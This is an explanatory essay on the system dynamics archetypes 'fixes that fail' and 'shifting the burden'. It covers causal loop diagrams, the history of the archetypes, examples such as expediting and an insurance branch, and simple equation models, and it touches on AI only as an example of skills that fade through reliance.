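# "Fixes that fail" and "shifting the burden": how quick remedies can weaken lasting ones, with applications to AI

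## What are feedback loops and system archetypes?

"Fixes that fail" and "shifting the burden" are two recurring patterns in system dynamics, the study of feedback in organisations and societies. In a fix that fails, a quick remedy relieves a problem but later brings it back through delayed side effects. For example, a factory saves money by skipping maintenance, then loses more than that to breakdowns a year later. When a burden shifts, the quick remedy relieves the symptoms while people neglect the lasting remedy or slowly lose the ability to carry it out. Teachers of management have used both patterns since about 1990 to explain why organisations keep having the same problems. Similar reasoning now appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). One worry is that people who rely on an AI assistant will lose the skill it replaces. Another is that cash payments to people whose work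 has disappeared will reduce the pressure on governments to make deeper reforms.

### Stocks, flows and loops

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in one quantity affects others and, through them, the first quantity again. A house with a thermostat contains one. The warmth in a room is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. Heat from the radiators is a flow that fills the stock, and heat leaking through the walls is a flow that drains it. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target and adjusts the boiler to close the gap. This is a balancing loop, which counteracts change. If someone opens a window, the boiler supplies more heat.

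Morecroft (2025), in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*, gives the usual formula for a loop of this kind:

corrective action = (desired level − apparent level) / time to correct the gap

The apparent temperature can differ from the actual one, as when a thermostat above a radiator reads warmer than the rest of the room. Morecroft makes the same point about managers, who often work from late or biased reports.

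To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose the room is at 14 degrees, the target is 20, and the time to correct the gap is half an hour. The thermostat resets the boiler every quarter of an hour, so each time it calls for enough heat to close half of the remaining gap, which means 3 degrees of warming at first, then 1.5, and so on. This example ignores the leaking walls for now. If the boiler's heat reaches the room immediately, the temperature rises gradually towards 20 and never passes it. Now suppose the boiler is slow, and its heat reaches the room half an hour late.

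| Minutes | Room with prompt boiler | Room with slow boiler | Warming called for, slow boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| 45 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 75 | 19.8 | 23.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 0 |

After an hour the slow-boiler room reaches 20 degrees and the thermostat switches the boiler off. But heat produced while the room was still cold is on its way through the pipes, and it warms the room by another 4.5 degrees, to 24.5. In a real house, heat would then leak through the walls until the room fell below 20, the boiler would start again too late, and the temperature would swing. The time between an action and its effect is called a delay, and here the delay alone makes an otherwise sensible rule work badly.

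Delay only partly explains why the slow-boiler house overshoots. Morecroft gives a fuller explanation from a 1975 paper by Nathaniel Mass and Peter Senge, who imagined rabbits breeding in a closed field. To overshoot its limit and fall back, the population would have to pass through a moment when births equal deaths. At that moment the population stops changing. Births and deaths depend only on the population, so they stop changing too, and the population stays where it is. A single stock that governs its own flows can therefore approach a limit but can't overshoot it. The slow-boiler house can overshoot because it has a second stock, the heat in the pipes, which keeps flowing into the room after the room reaches its target temperature. The harm from a quick remedy can also sit in a second stock that nobody is monitoring, such as worn machinery or a fading skill.

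The other kind of loop is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change. For example, a couple might share an electric blanket whose two controls have been swapped, so that each person's dial heats the other's side. She feels cold and turns her dial up, which heats his side. He turns his dial down, which cools hers, so she turns her dial up again. Both are following the same reasonable rule as the thermostat, but because the controls are swapped, her side keeps getting colder and his keeps getting hotter.

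### How to read a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram consists of variable names connected by arrows. Each arrow represents a claim that one variable affects another. The arrow's sign is plus if the two variables move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. A double line across an arrow marks a delay, a convention used in The Open University's *Causal loop diagrams*.

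In the thermostat's diagram, the arrow from room temperature to the gap has a minus sign, because a warmer room means a smaller gap. The arrow from the gap to boiler output has a plus sign. The arrow from boiler output to the heat reaching the room also has a plus sign, and a double line if the boiler is slow. A final arrow with a plus sign runs from that heat to room temperature and closes the loop.

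In *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, published in The Systems Thinker, John Sterman, who directed MIT's system dynamics group, describes two ways to tell whether a loop is balancing or reinforcing. The faster one is to count the minus signs. An odd number makes the loop balancing, and an even number, including zero, makes it reinforcing. The thermostat's loop has one minus sign. The blanket's loop has two, because each person turns their own dial down when they get warmer. Its other two links are positive, since turning up either dial warms the other person. The rule works because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, and two reversals cancel out.

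Sterman's slower method, which he calls the right way, is to imagine a small change in any variable and trace its effect around the loop to see whether it strengthens or opposes the original change. He prefers this method because people easily mislabel an arrow or miscount the signs, and one such mistake makes a balancing loop look like a reinforcing one.

The plus and minus signs in these diagrams can be misread. SERC's *Using Causal Loop Diagrams to depict feedback loops*, a guide for science teachers, recommends the letters S (same) and O (opposite) instead, because students tend to read a plus as a prediction that the next variable will go up. Sterman keeps plus and minus because the letters are wrong where a flow meets a stock. In the heating example, when the slow boiler's delivery drops from 3 degrees per quarter-hour to 1.5, the room keeps warming, but more slowly, so its temperature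 does not move in the same direction as the delivery. The safest reading of a plus is that more of the cause gives more of the effect than there would otherwise have been.

Sometimes a link between two variables cannot be given a single sign. In Sterman's example, raising a firm's price may raise or lower its revenue. He advises looking for two routes and drawing both. Here, a higher price increases the income from each unit sold but reduces the number of units sold. A quick remedy often has the same ambiguity, because it may make the problem both smaller and larger, by separate routes and at different speeds. A diagram that shows both routes is already close to an archetype.

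An arrow in these diagrams must stand for a cause, not just a correlation. Sterman notes that ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but it would be wrong to draw an arrow from one to the other. The diagrams also contain no quantities. Those of the prompt boiler and the slow boiler differ by one double line, and neither shows whether the room will overshoot by a tenth of a degree or by ten degrees. Morecroft considers simulation the only rigorous way to work out how a structure will behave over time, because people's expectations about this are often misleading.

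### Where the archetypes came from

A system archetype is a small arrangement of loops that is supposed to recur in many settings and produce a typical course of events in each. The idea goes back to Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics. In a 1989 talk, *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalled a puzzle at General Electric. The company's household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts and then had to lay off half their staff a few years later. Managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester found out how they made decisions about hiring and stock, then used those rules to calculate inventories, employees and orders week by week in a notebook. He found that employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant, which is the same pattern as in the heating table.

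If the swings come from the structure, then anything else with the same structure should swing too. Forrester (1994), in *Learning through System Dynamics as Preparation for the 21st Century*, says that relabelling the two stocks in a simple pendulum model turns it into a model of employment and inventories. He also recalls some doctors describing an experimental treatment to him without mentioning its results. From the behaviour of his model of growing and decaying cities, he predicted that the treatment would make the pancreas waste away, and they told him that it did. This is a single success reported by Forrester himself, and he gives no count of predictions that failed.

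In 1980 Forrester called for a library of fundamental structures and wrote that "probably twenty basic structures" would span 90 per cent of the policy issues that most managers encounter. Lane and Smart (1994), in *Mad, Bad and Dangerous To Know?*, a history of the idea, credit this claim with an enormous impact on the field and compare the search that followed to the quest for the holy grail. They also think that nobody can ever prove the claim. Rockart (2004), in *Might Twenty Models Cover Ninety Percent of All Situations Managers Encounter?*, argues instead that a test is feasible in principle but would take a great deal of replication that the field had not done.

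Rockart also argues that by "structures" Forrester appears to have meant complete computer models, each with equations and a definite kind of situation attached, rather than small sets of loops. Rockart's example of a good candidate is the Bass diffusion model, which describes how a new product spreads. Its stocks are numbers of people, its flow is people per unit of time, and researchers have fitted it to a wide range of products. Reduced to an archetype, the model becomes "limits to growth", one reinforcing loop that runs into one balancing loop, but many other models with quite different contents reduce to the same archetype. A manager who recognises the archetype therefore still lacks evidence that those loops matter most in her own case. So although the untested claim about twenty structures is often mentioned alongside the archetypes, it doesn't support them.

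The archetypes as people draw them today owe more to Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Her article "Whole Earth Models and Systems" appeared in the magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly* in the summer of 1982. According to Lane and Smart, she took general lessons from Forrester's book *Urban Dynamics* (1969), added some of her own, and drew them as simple causal loop diagrams. She wanted "computer-free systems insights that any adult can carry in his or her head". One of these insights was "shifting the burden to the intervenor", where an outside party takes over a task that the system used to do for itself. Part of her book *Thinking in Systems* later came from this article.

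*Urban Dynamics* also contains an early and widely disputed example of a remedy that worsens the problem it is meant to solve. Forrester argued that cheap housing made poor cities poorer because it took up land that employers could have used and drew in more people who needed jobs. Lane and Smart describe his model as a hypothesis based on carefully argued assumptions, whereas he had distilled his earlier models from case studies and data. The housing argument therefore illustrates the pattern but is poor evidence that the pattern is common.

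Senge, of the rabbit paper, carried Meadows's diagrams to a mass readership. His management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) calls archetypes patterns of structure "that recur again and again" and sets them out in an appendix. Lane and Smart trace the form of half of them, and the style of all, to Meadows's article. Daniel Kim's teaching booklet of 1992 made a procedure out of them: start from a troubling event, trace similar events over a period, then use the archetype to identify the structure responsible. (Lane and Smart object that this last step is much bolder than it looks.)

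Nobody has fixed the number of archetypes. Wolstenholme and Corben (1993), in *Towards a Core set of Archetypal Structure in System Dynamics*, credit Senge with eight. Braun (2002), in *The System Archetypes*, a widely used teaching text, lists ten, given here in alphabetical order:

- accidental adversaries
- the attractiveness principle
- eroding goals
- escalation
- fixes that fail
- growth and underinvestment
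- limits to growth
- shifting the burden
- success to the successful
- tragedy of the commons

Most of the archetypes have self-explanatory names. Eroding goals, for example, is the habit of lowering a target instead of improving the performance that falls short of it. Braun recommends using the archetypes to diagnose recurring problems and to check a plan for problems before anyone adopts it. He warns that an archetype is rarely a sufficient model by itself, because it leaves out variables that matter in the particular organisation.

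In "fixes that fail", a remedy reduces a problem (a balancing loop), but its side effects more slowly make the problem worse, which leads people to use more of the remedy (a reinforcing loop). In "shifting the burden", two competing balancing loops act on the same problem. One works through a symptomatic fix, which relieves the visible effects, and the other through a fundamental solution, which removes the cause. Using the symptomatic fix weakens the fundamental solution.

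## How do "fixes that fail" and "shifting the burden" work, and how do they differ?

### Fixes that fail

The diagram of "fixes that fail" has three variables: a problem symptom, a fix and an unintended consequence. Kim (1992), in *Systems Archetypes I*, illustrates it with a semiconductor manufacturer that has fallen behind on its shipments. Customers who don't get their chips will have to stop their own production lines. When one calls to complain, the manufacturer sends an employee to find that customer's order and rush it through the factory, a practice called expediting. The order ships and the customer is satisfied. But the factory makes more than a hundred kinds of chip, and a chip can need 50 or more production steps, so rushing one order disrupts work on the others. Some of those orders then miss their delivery dates, more customers call, and the manufacturer expedites their orders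 too.

Four arrows connect the variables. More complaints lead to more expediting (plus), and more expediting leads to fewer complaints (minus). These two arrows form a balancing loop, which works as the manufacturer intends. More expediting also leads, after a delay, to more disruption (plus), and more disruption leads to more complaints (plus). The loop from complaints to expediting to disruption and back to complaints has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing.

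In "fixes that fail", a fix has side effects that cause "the original problem symptom to return to its previous level or even get worse", according to Kim's *Systems Archetypes at a Glance*, a summary based on Senge's *The Fifth Discipline*. People then apply the same fix again. On a graph, the symptom dips after each fix and then climbs back, often to a higher peak.

Both loops pass through the fix, so the manufacturer can't have the relief without the side effect. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes Basics* (2016), a workbook for managers, points out that the more often people apply the fix, the more often they set off the harm. It also notes that the side effect takes time to occur and that people may take even longer to notice it. A manager who expedites an order on Monday may please the customer by Wednesday, but the missed deliveries come weeks later, when many other things could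 have caused them.

Kim thinks that people who fall into this pattern usually know the quick fix has a downside, but that the pain of doing nothing is more immediate. The workbook gives the examples of a politician soon up for re-election and a company that has promised its shareholders a good quarter.

Kim also claims that the reinforcing loop guarantees that new problems will outpace the solutions. The diagram doesn't support this, because it doesn't show how many new problems each fix causes. If expediting ten orders makes five others late, expediting those five makes only two or three more late, and the delays die out. But if expediting the first ten makes fifteen others late, the delays grow.

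### Shifting the burden

In the workbook's definition of "shifting the burden", using a symptomatic fix "lessens the pressure for implementing a more fundamental solution". The fix's side effects can also make that solution harder to carry out.

A common teaching example is the local branch of an insurance company, which The Systems Thinker calls Southeast Mutual. It is a story without dates or figures, so it can explain the structure but can't show how often such things happen. The four main variables are:

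- the problem symptom, which is the pressure to settle complex claims
- the symptomatic fix, which is to have experts from head office settle them
- the fundamental solution, which is to train local adjusters (the staff who assess claims) and so raise the branch's capability
- the side effect, which is that talented adjusters leave the branch

In one balancing loop, the pressure leads the branch to call in head office (plus), and head office's work reduces the pressure (minus). In the other, the pressure gives the branch a reason to train its own people (plus), training raises the branch's capability after a delay (plus), and greater capability reduces the pressure (minus). Either head office or a trained branch could handle the complex claims, but head office can do it sooner, so it gets the work.

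The reinforcing loop works through staff departures. When head office takes more claims, more of the branch's talented adjusters leave (plus). Their departure lowers the branch's capability (minus), lower capability increases pressure (minus), and more pressure sends more claims to head office (plus). The loop is reinforcing because the two minus signs cancel out.

In the story, the branch receives a large claim that is beyond its expertise, so head office sends a team to settle it while the local staff carry on with routine work. Everyone agrees that this is sensible, because such claims are too rare to justify keeping experts in every branch. Over time, adjusters learn that they must move to head office or another company if they want to work on difficult claims. The most talented leave, and the branch struggles to find equally capable replacements. More and more claims are then too hard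 for the branch, although the claims may be no harder than before. Meanwhile, the head office team becomes more efficient with practice, which gives the branch another reason to call on it.

In the workbook's version, the head office team becomes overloaded and responds slowly, the branches can't step in, and customers leave. Training would have taken time and money, and the quality of settlements might have fallen at first while the local staff learned from their mistakes.

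To illustrate the decline, suppose the branch receives 60 complex claims a year and has 11 skilled adjusters, who can each settle five. In the first year, it settles 55 and sends the other five to head office. Suppose also that at the end of each year, one skilled adjuster leaves for every five claims sent to head office that year, and the branch does not hire or train replacements.

| Year | Skilled adjusters | Complex claims settled by the branch | Complex claims settled by head office |
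|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 55 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The branch and head office together settle all 60 claims every year, so a manager who checks only for unsettled claims will see nothing wrong. The problem shows up in how the claims are split between the two right-hand columns. When plotted as lines, the columns cross between the third and fourth years, forming the X shape that the workbook describes as typical of this archetype.

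The timing of the training also matters. If the branch trained one new skilled adjuster a year from the start, it would replace the one who leaves and stay at 11. If it began a year later, training one a year would not be enough, because two adjusters would leave at the end of that year, then three, then five.

People can leave for reasons other than ambition. Braun describes a factory that calls in its research staff whenever production has problems. The production workers get no training in solving these problems themselves, become disaffected and leave.

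### Loss of pressure and loss of capacity

Sending claims to head office harms the branch in two ways. The branch loses the pressure to pay for training, because head office always settles the claims. It also loses capacity, because the people who could have settled complex claims, or taught others to do it, are leaving.

Writers on the archetype don't always separate the loss of pressure to apply the fundamental solution from the loss of ability to apply it. Braun's general statement mentions only the loss of pressure, although the factory in his example also loses capable staff. isee systems' *Shifting the Burden* (2010), an article from a simulation software company, combines the two, saying that the side effect acts on the "desire or ability" to apply the fundamental solution. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden* separates them, saying that the symptomatic fix diverts attention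 from the source of the problem and, less visibly, makes the fundamental solution less workable over time.

Either kind of harm can happen without the other. In one example from the workbook, an architects' office buys a blueprint scanner, and Marty, an intern who already knows how to use one, promises to teach everybody. But the architects are always in a hurry, so they ask him to do their scanning for them. Six months later, his internship is nearly over and none of them has learned. They haven't lost a skill, because they never had it, but they had no pressing reason to learn while Marty was there. When he leaves, they can pay him to come back and teach them for a morning, or struggle through the instruction book.

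A quick remedy can reduce the capacity for a lasting one without reducing the pressure to pursue it. If a farmer would much rather rely on pests' natural predators but sprays her crops with a pesticide that kills the predators too, her alternative gets weaker however much she wants it. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows says that an intervention can undermine a system's capacity to look after itself through "active destruction or simple neglect". The pesticide is an example of destruction, while a skill that fades because nobody practises it is an example of neglect.

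The two kinds of harm also follow different routes through the diagram. Loss of pressure needs only the two balancing loops. The symptomatic fix reduces the symptom, and a milder symptom gives people less reason to work on the fundamental solution. If the symptom gets worse again, that reason gets stronger, so the workbook overstates the effect when it describes this route as a vicious cycle in the shape of a figure eight. Loss of pressure can delay a lasting remedy, perhaps indefinitely, but it doesn't by itself make people need more and more of the quick one. That happens only if the underlying problem grows while nobody attends to it, or if the reinforcing loop erodes the capacity to deal with it.

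Lost capacity is also harder to restore than lost pressure. Pressure returns as soon as the symptom does, but capacity is a stock that people have to rebuild. isee systems similarly says that modellers must treat the side effect as a stock, because it persists, and the application of either remedy as a flow.

Its own example is a person who takes home $2,000 a month, starts spending $3,000, and has $5,000 in savings. The savings last five months, and after that credit cards cover the difference. At the beginning, the fundamental solution is to cut spending by $1,000 a month. After 30 months of the simulation, the debt is over $35,000 and the interest is almost $600 a month, so the person would have to cut about $1,600 a month just to stop the debt from growing. By then they may be more anxious to act than ever, but the solution is much harder to carry out.

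### Intervenors, addiction and eroding goals

In the variant that Meadows called shifting the burden to the intervenor, the symptomatic fix is help from an outside party. In the insurance branch example, head office is the intervenor. The Systems Thinker also gives Kim's example of Helen Keller, the American author who was blind and deaf from early childhood. Whenever Helen failed at something, her parents helped her. She learned that they would accommodate her whatever she did, and each rescue strengthened their belief that she was helpless.

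The problem symptom here is Helen's failure to cope, the symptomatic fix is her parents' help, and the fundamental solution is for Helen to develop her own abilities. As a side effect of the help, her parents take on more and more responsibility for her. The pattern ended when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, refused to let her remain dependent, and Helen later graduated from Radcliffe College. Sullivan was also an outsider who stepped in to help, but she taught Helen to do the things her parents had been doing for her.

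Meadows suggests why neither side sees the trap in time. The intervenor wants to help a little and doesn't foresee that the recipients will grow more dependent, which may eventually strain the intervenor's resources. The recipients don't consider that they are giving up some control and becoming more vulnerable.

She also says that shifting a burden to an intervenor can be a good thing. Before vaccination, populations had built up partial natural immunity to smallpox. She considers complete protection from a vaccine clearly preferable, "if it lasts". A population that relied on the vaccine would gradually lose its natural immunity but could still be better off. So a decline in capacity doesn't by itself show that relying on something else was a mistake. That also depends on how well the replacement works and how likely it is to remain available.

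Meadows uses "addiction" as another name for the same trap, whereas Kim reserves it for cases where the side effect becomes a bigger problem than the original symptom. His example is coffee. A tired person could get more sleep or exercise, but coffee works immediately. Over time the body comes to rely on regular doses, and the dependence takes attention away from sleep and exercise.

Kim's example from business is crisis management. A company is running late with an important new product, so it appoints a crisis manager and lets him ignore the usual rules. He launches the product on time and the company rewards him as a hero. The upheaval disrupts other work and causes the next crisis, while nobody improves the way the company runs its projects. Managers also learn that a crisis brings freedom and recognition they can't get in any other way, which gives the company a reason, unrelated to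 late products, to keep relying on crisis managers. Kim concludes that the company can become addicted to creating crises.

Eroding goals, which Kim calls "drifting goals", is a closely related pattern in which the quick fix is to lower the target. In the thermostat example, where the room is at 14 degrees and the target is 20, someone could turn the target down to 14. The gap would disappear at once, but the room would stay cold. The diagram has two balancing loops that act on the same gap. In one, people take action that improves the actual condition after a delay. In the other, the gap creates pressure to lower the goal, and lowering it closes the gap immediately. Kim's example is a company that once found an eight-week delivery delay intolerable and now accepts it as the goal.

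Kim also applies this pattern to the US federal budget. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law set limits on the deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded them. It was meant to set a standard that the usual political pressures couldn't move. By July 1990 Senator Rudman, one of the law's sponsors, was suggesting that the limits might change, provided the deficit was also greatly reduced.

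Eroding goals is the simplest case of loss of pressure. Lowering the goal removes the gap that gave people a reason to improve, though it does not in itself reduce their ability to do so. Braun points out that lowering a goal is sometimes right, because the original may have been unattainable or based on a bad forecast. The archetype applies only when people lower the goal because of the gap itself, not because of new information.

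### Telling the two archetypes apart

The workbook describes "shifting the burden" as an expansion of "fixes that fail". Both begin with a quick remedy that works for a while but has a harmful side effect. In "fixes that fail" the side effect adds to the problem, while in "shifting the burden" it weakens another remedy.

Some cases fit both descriptions. The workbook's example of "fixes that fail" includes an entrepreneur who borrows to cover a cash shortage, which the interest payments then worsen. The isee systems example of "shifting the burden" is nearly the same, but about a household. Debt can increase the need for cash and also make it harder to balance the budget, so either label is correct. An analyst who considers only how borrowing affects the shortage will draw "fixes that fail", while one who also considers what the borrower could have done instead will draw "shifting the burden"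 and must then decide which alternative counts as fundamental.

The difference matters most when people stop using the quick remedy. If the chip manufacturer stops expediting, complaints rise at first because urgent orders have to wait their turn. Then the disruption clears and more orders leave on time. This recovery is possible only if the damage is reversible, and the workbook warns that it sometimes isn't.

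In the insurance example, what happens depends on when head office withdraws. With the invented numbers above, withdrawal in the second year would leave ten of the 60 claims unsettled, and withdrawal in the fourth would leave 40. The pressure to train people would then return in full, but only four skilled adjusters would be left to train them while also handling claims.

| | Fixes that fail | Shifting the burden |
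|---|---|---|
| Loops | One balancing loop (problem, fix, relief) and one delayed reinforcing loop (fix, side effect, more of the problem) | Two balancing loops that compete to relieve the same symptom, and a reinforcing loop in which the symptomatic fix weakens the fundamental solution |
| What gets worse | The problem itself | The will to apply the fundamental solution, the ability to apply it, or both |
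| What an observer sees first | Relief, followed by the return of the same problem, often in a worse form | A symptom that seems under control, while people use the symptomatic fix more and the fundamental solution less |
| What happens when people withdraw the fix | The problem gets worse at first, then eases as the side effects fade, unless the damage is permanent | The symptom returns. If only pressure was lost, people can turn to the fundamental solution straight away. If capacity was lost, they must rebuild it first |

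## Under what conditions does a fix fail?

A causal loop diagram doesn't show whether a fix will fail, because the outcome depends on how strong the loops are. Dowling, MacDonald and Richardson (1995), in *Simulation of Systems Archetypes*, ran into this problem when they turned Senge's diagrams of both archetypes into computer models. They built two different models from the "fixes that fail" diagram. One treated the fix as a flow that drains the problem, and the other treated it as a stock that builds up and wears out, as a team of expediters might if a factory hired them gradually. Both models produced the relief and relapse that Senge describes, and the modellers could not decide which was better.

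### Fixes that fail: relief against side effects

Bourguet-Diaz and Pérez-Salazar (2003), in *On Mathematical Structures for Systems Archetypes*, propose a very short pair of equations for "fixes that fail":

P′ = aC − bP

C′ = cP(t − d)

P is the size of the problem, C is the stock of harmful consequences, and P′ and C′ are their monthly rates of change. People use more of the fix when the problem is larger, so the fix removes the problem at the rate bP. The consequences add to the problem at the rate aC. They grow in proportion to P(t − d), the size of the problem d months earlier, because that determined how much of the fix people used then.

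In the paper's example, a and b are both 0.5, c is 0.4 and the delay is five months. The problem starts at 50, with no consequences yet. The program listing under this example belongs to another archetype, so the figures below come from solving the equations, assuming nobody used the fix before month 0.

For five months no side effects arrive, and the problem shrinks from 50 to about 4. It reaches its lowest point just after month 5 and then starts to grow. By month 10 it is back near 29, and shortly before month 15 it passes 50. In the long run it doubles about every five months. (The paper's own graph stops at month 12, when the problem is still smaller than it was at the start.)

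No positive values of a, b and c could have prevented this. Nothing in the equations ever reduces C, so each consequence goes on adding to the problem for ever, and even a tiny side effect eventually overwhelms the fix. The equations therefore assume the failure they are supposed to explain. In the chip factory, by contrast, the disruption from a rushed order clears after a while. To allow for that, suppose that the consequences fade at a rate r:

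C′ = cP(t − d) − rC

The fix can now succeed or fail. One unit of the problem lasts 1/b months on average before the fix removes it, and in that time it produces c/b units of consequences. Each unit of consequences lasts 1/r months on average and adds a/r units to the problem. Each unit of the problem therefore leads to ac/(br) new units. The problem dies out if this ratio is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the fix succeeds if br is greater than ac. In the example, r must exceed 0.4.

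In the earlier expediting example, this ratio was 0.5 when the delays died out and 1.5 when they grew.

| Month | Problem if the consequences never fade (r = 0) | Problem if they fade quickly (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 28.8 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 51.6 | 6.0 |

The two columns are identical up to month 5, so a manager can't tell from early results which situation she is in. A relapse isn't conclusive either, because with r at 0.6 the problem more than doubles between months 5 and 8 even though the fix eventually succeeds. To succeed, however, the fix has to remove 150 units in total, three times the original problem. The ratio is two-thirds, so removing the first 50 units leads to another 33, removing those leads to another 22, and so on.

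### What delay and strength change

The delay between the fix and its side effects affects when the failure appears, but does not determine whether it happens. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014) proves a theorem that covers linear systems in which no quantity can become negative and each can only add to the others. Such a system settles down with a delay of any limited length, even one that varies, if and only if it would settle down with no delay. The equations above, with recovery included, meet those conditions.

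Delay has a different effect here than in the heating example because it is in a different kind of loop. The slow boiler's delay was in a balancing loop, where a late correction can push the temperature the wrong way. In "fixes that fail", the delay is in the reinforcing loop, where late harm pushes in the same direction as early harm would have.

Delay does slow both recovery and failure. With r at 0.6, the problem in the long run halves about every 15 months, compared with about every seven without the delay. With r at zero, it doubles in about five months, compared with less than three without the delay. A long delay also gives people more time to believe in a failing fix. The figures assume that people keep applying the fix by the same rule. If they instead stopped as soon as they saw the harm, a longer delay would let them do more damage first.

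Applying the fix more forcefully may not change the outcome either. Suppose the fix leaves behind k units of consequences for each unit of the problem it removes. Then c equals kb, and the condition for success, br > akb, simplifies to r > ak. Success then depends on how much harm each use does and how fast the harm clears, but not on b, the strength of the fix. In the example k is 0.8, so r must still exceed 0.4. If people doubled b to 1, the problem would fall to about 0.3 instead of 4 by month 5. But a fix of any strength has to remove the same 50 units, and removing them leaves 40 units of consequences.

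The strength of the fix, b, cancels out only if nothing else removes the problem. If the problem also fades by itself at a rate n, the condition becomes r > ak × b/(b + n), and a gentler fix can succeed where a stronger one fails. With n at 0.5 and r at 0.3, for example, a fix with b = 0.5 works because r only needs to exceed 0.2, but a fix with b = 2 fails because r would need to exceed 0.32. The stronger fix removes more of the problem that would otherwise have faded without side effects.

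Dowling and her colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion from their own model, that even a "stronger" fix fails in the long run. But under the equations in their appendix, whether the fix fails can depend on how large the problem is at the start. In the version where the fix is a flow, it removes a quarter of the problem each period, and a tenth of the consequences dissipates. The consequences don't affect the problem until they reach 20. At 50 they add 12.5 units to it per period, and at 100 they add 49. Dowling and her colleagues started the problem at 100, which pushes the consequences far past 20, and the problem comes back. If it starts at 30 instead, the problem dies out because the consequences peak at about 18.

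The same loops with the same strengths can therefore lead to success or failure, depending on where the system starts. The set of starting points that lead to the same end state is called a basin of attraction. In this model, a problem of 30 is in the basin that leads to recovery, and a problem of 100 is outside it. The linear equations of 2003 have no such boundary, because they make harm proportional to use at every scale. Many real side effects probably aren't proportional to use. For example, a factory may be able to absorb one rushed order a week but not ten.

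### A flawed model of shifting the burden

For "shifting the burden", Bourguet-Diaz and Pérez-Salazar offer another pair of equations, in which the letters have new meanings:

P′ = −aP − (b − cE)P

E′ = adP

P is now the symptom and E is the side effect of the symptomatic fix. The fix removes the symptom at the rate aP. The fundamental solution removes it at the rate (b − cE)P, where b is the solution's initial strength and cE is how much the side effect has weakened it. The side effect grows in proportion to use of the fix, at a rate set by d. In the paper's example, time is in days, a is 0.10, b is 0.05, c is 1, d is 0.01 and the symptom starts at 20. No new problems arrive, and the side effect never fades.

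Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and shows how the symptom changes as the side effect builds up:

dP/dE = (cE − a − b)/(ad) = 1000E − 150

Since P is 20 when E is zero, integrating gives:

P = 20 − 150E + 500E²

This curve is a parabola with its lowest point at E = 0.15, where P is 8.75. The system reaches that point around day 13. After that, the damage to the fundamental solution outweighs the combined relief from both remedies, and the symptom is back at 20 by about day 26.

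A different starting value would only move the curve up or down. The symptom can fall by at most 11.25 before it starts rising again, so a symptom that started below 11.25 would have disappeared before then. As before, whether the same structure succeeds depends on the size of the problem, but now it also depends on the strength of the fix. In general, the largest possible fall is (a + b)²/(2acd). Tripling a to 0.3 raises it to about 20.4, just enough to eliminate the starting symptom of 20.

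These results depend on a mistake, although the early relief and later relapse seem to confirm the archetype. The strength of the fundamental solution, b − cE, reaches zero when E is 0.05, on about day 3. In the equations it then becomes negative, which means that people's own efforts to solve the problem create more of it. By day 30 those efforts add about 19 units a day, while the fix removes about 5. The symptom becomes infinite shortly before day 37, but the paper's graph doesn't show this because it ends at day 30.

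Senge's definition, which the paper quotes, refers only to abilities that "atrophy or become disabled". It doesn't include unskilled people making a problem worse, though that sometimes happens. For example, an insurance adjuster who has forgotten how to settle complex claims leaves them unsettled but doesn't create new ones.

Suppose that the strength of the fundamental solution cannot fall below zero. On day 3 the symptom is 13.75, and from then on only the fix reduces it, by 10 per cent a day. By day 15 it is down to about 4.2. The symptom no longer relapses, and the threshold of 11.25 no longer exists. While people use the fix, the symptom fades whatever its starting value.

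The failure now shows only when they withdraw the fix. If they stop on day 15, the remaining 4.2 units stay permanently because nobody can deal with them, and so does any new problem that arrives later. If they had never used the fix, the undamaged fundamental solution would have brought the symptom down to the same level by about day 31 and continued towards zero, so the fix leaves them better off only for the first month.

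The corrected version also fits the insurance example better than the original, because the branch's loss of skill stays hidden until head office leaves.

Dowling and colleagues avoid the mistake in their model of this archetype. They make the atrophy in each period proportional to what remains of the fundamental solution, so the solution can shrink towards zero but not beyond it. They also add a reinforcing loop, which isn't in Senge's diagram, that makes the symptom grow by itself. When they run the model with the symptomatic fix, the fundamental solution grows at first and then decays, while the symptom falls and then stays at a tolerable level, so the fix leads neither to collapse nor to a cure. Without the symptomatic fix, the symptom gets worse before it falls towards zero.

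### A backlog that never stops arriving

An organisation usually faces a stream of new work rather than a single problem it can clear permanently, so the model in this part adds such a stream. The model's form and numbers are invented to show how the pieces interact, and it has not been fitted to any organisation.

S′ = u − (f + k)S

k′ = q[Kk/(f + k) − k]

An organisation has a backlog of S cases and receives u = 10 new cases a week. Its staff clear kS cases a week, where k is their capacity, and an outside helper clears fS, so the staff do a share k/(f + k) of the work. Staff keep up only the skill they practise, so their capacity moves towards K times that share, where K = 0.5 is the capacity of staff who do all the work themselves. Capacity adjusts at a rate of q = 0.05 a week, so it changes much more slowly than the backlog.

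Without outside help, k is 0.5 and the backlog stays at 20, because clearing half of 20 each week matches the 10 that arrive. Then a helper with f = 0.3 joins.

| Week | Backlog | Own capacity (k) | Share of the work done by own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20.0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 5 | 13.2 | 0.46 | 60% |
| 26 | 15.4 | 0.34 | 53% |
| 52 | 17.3 | 0.27 | 48% |
| 104 | 19.1 | 0.22 | 43% |
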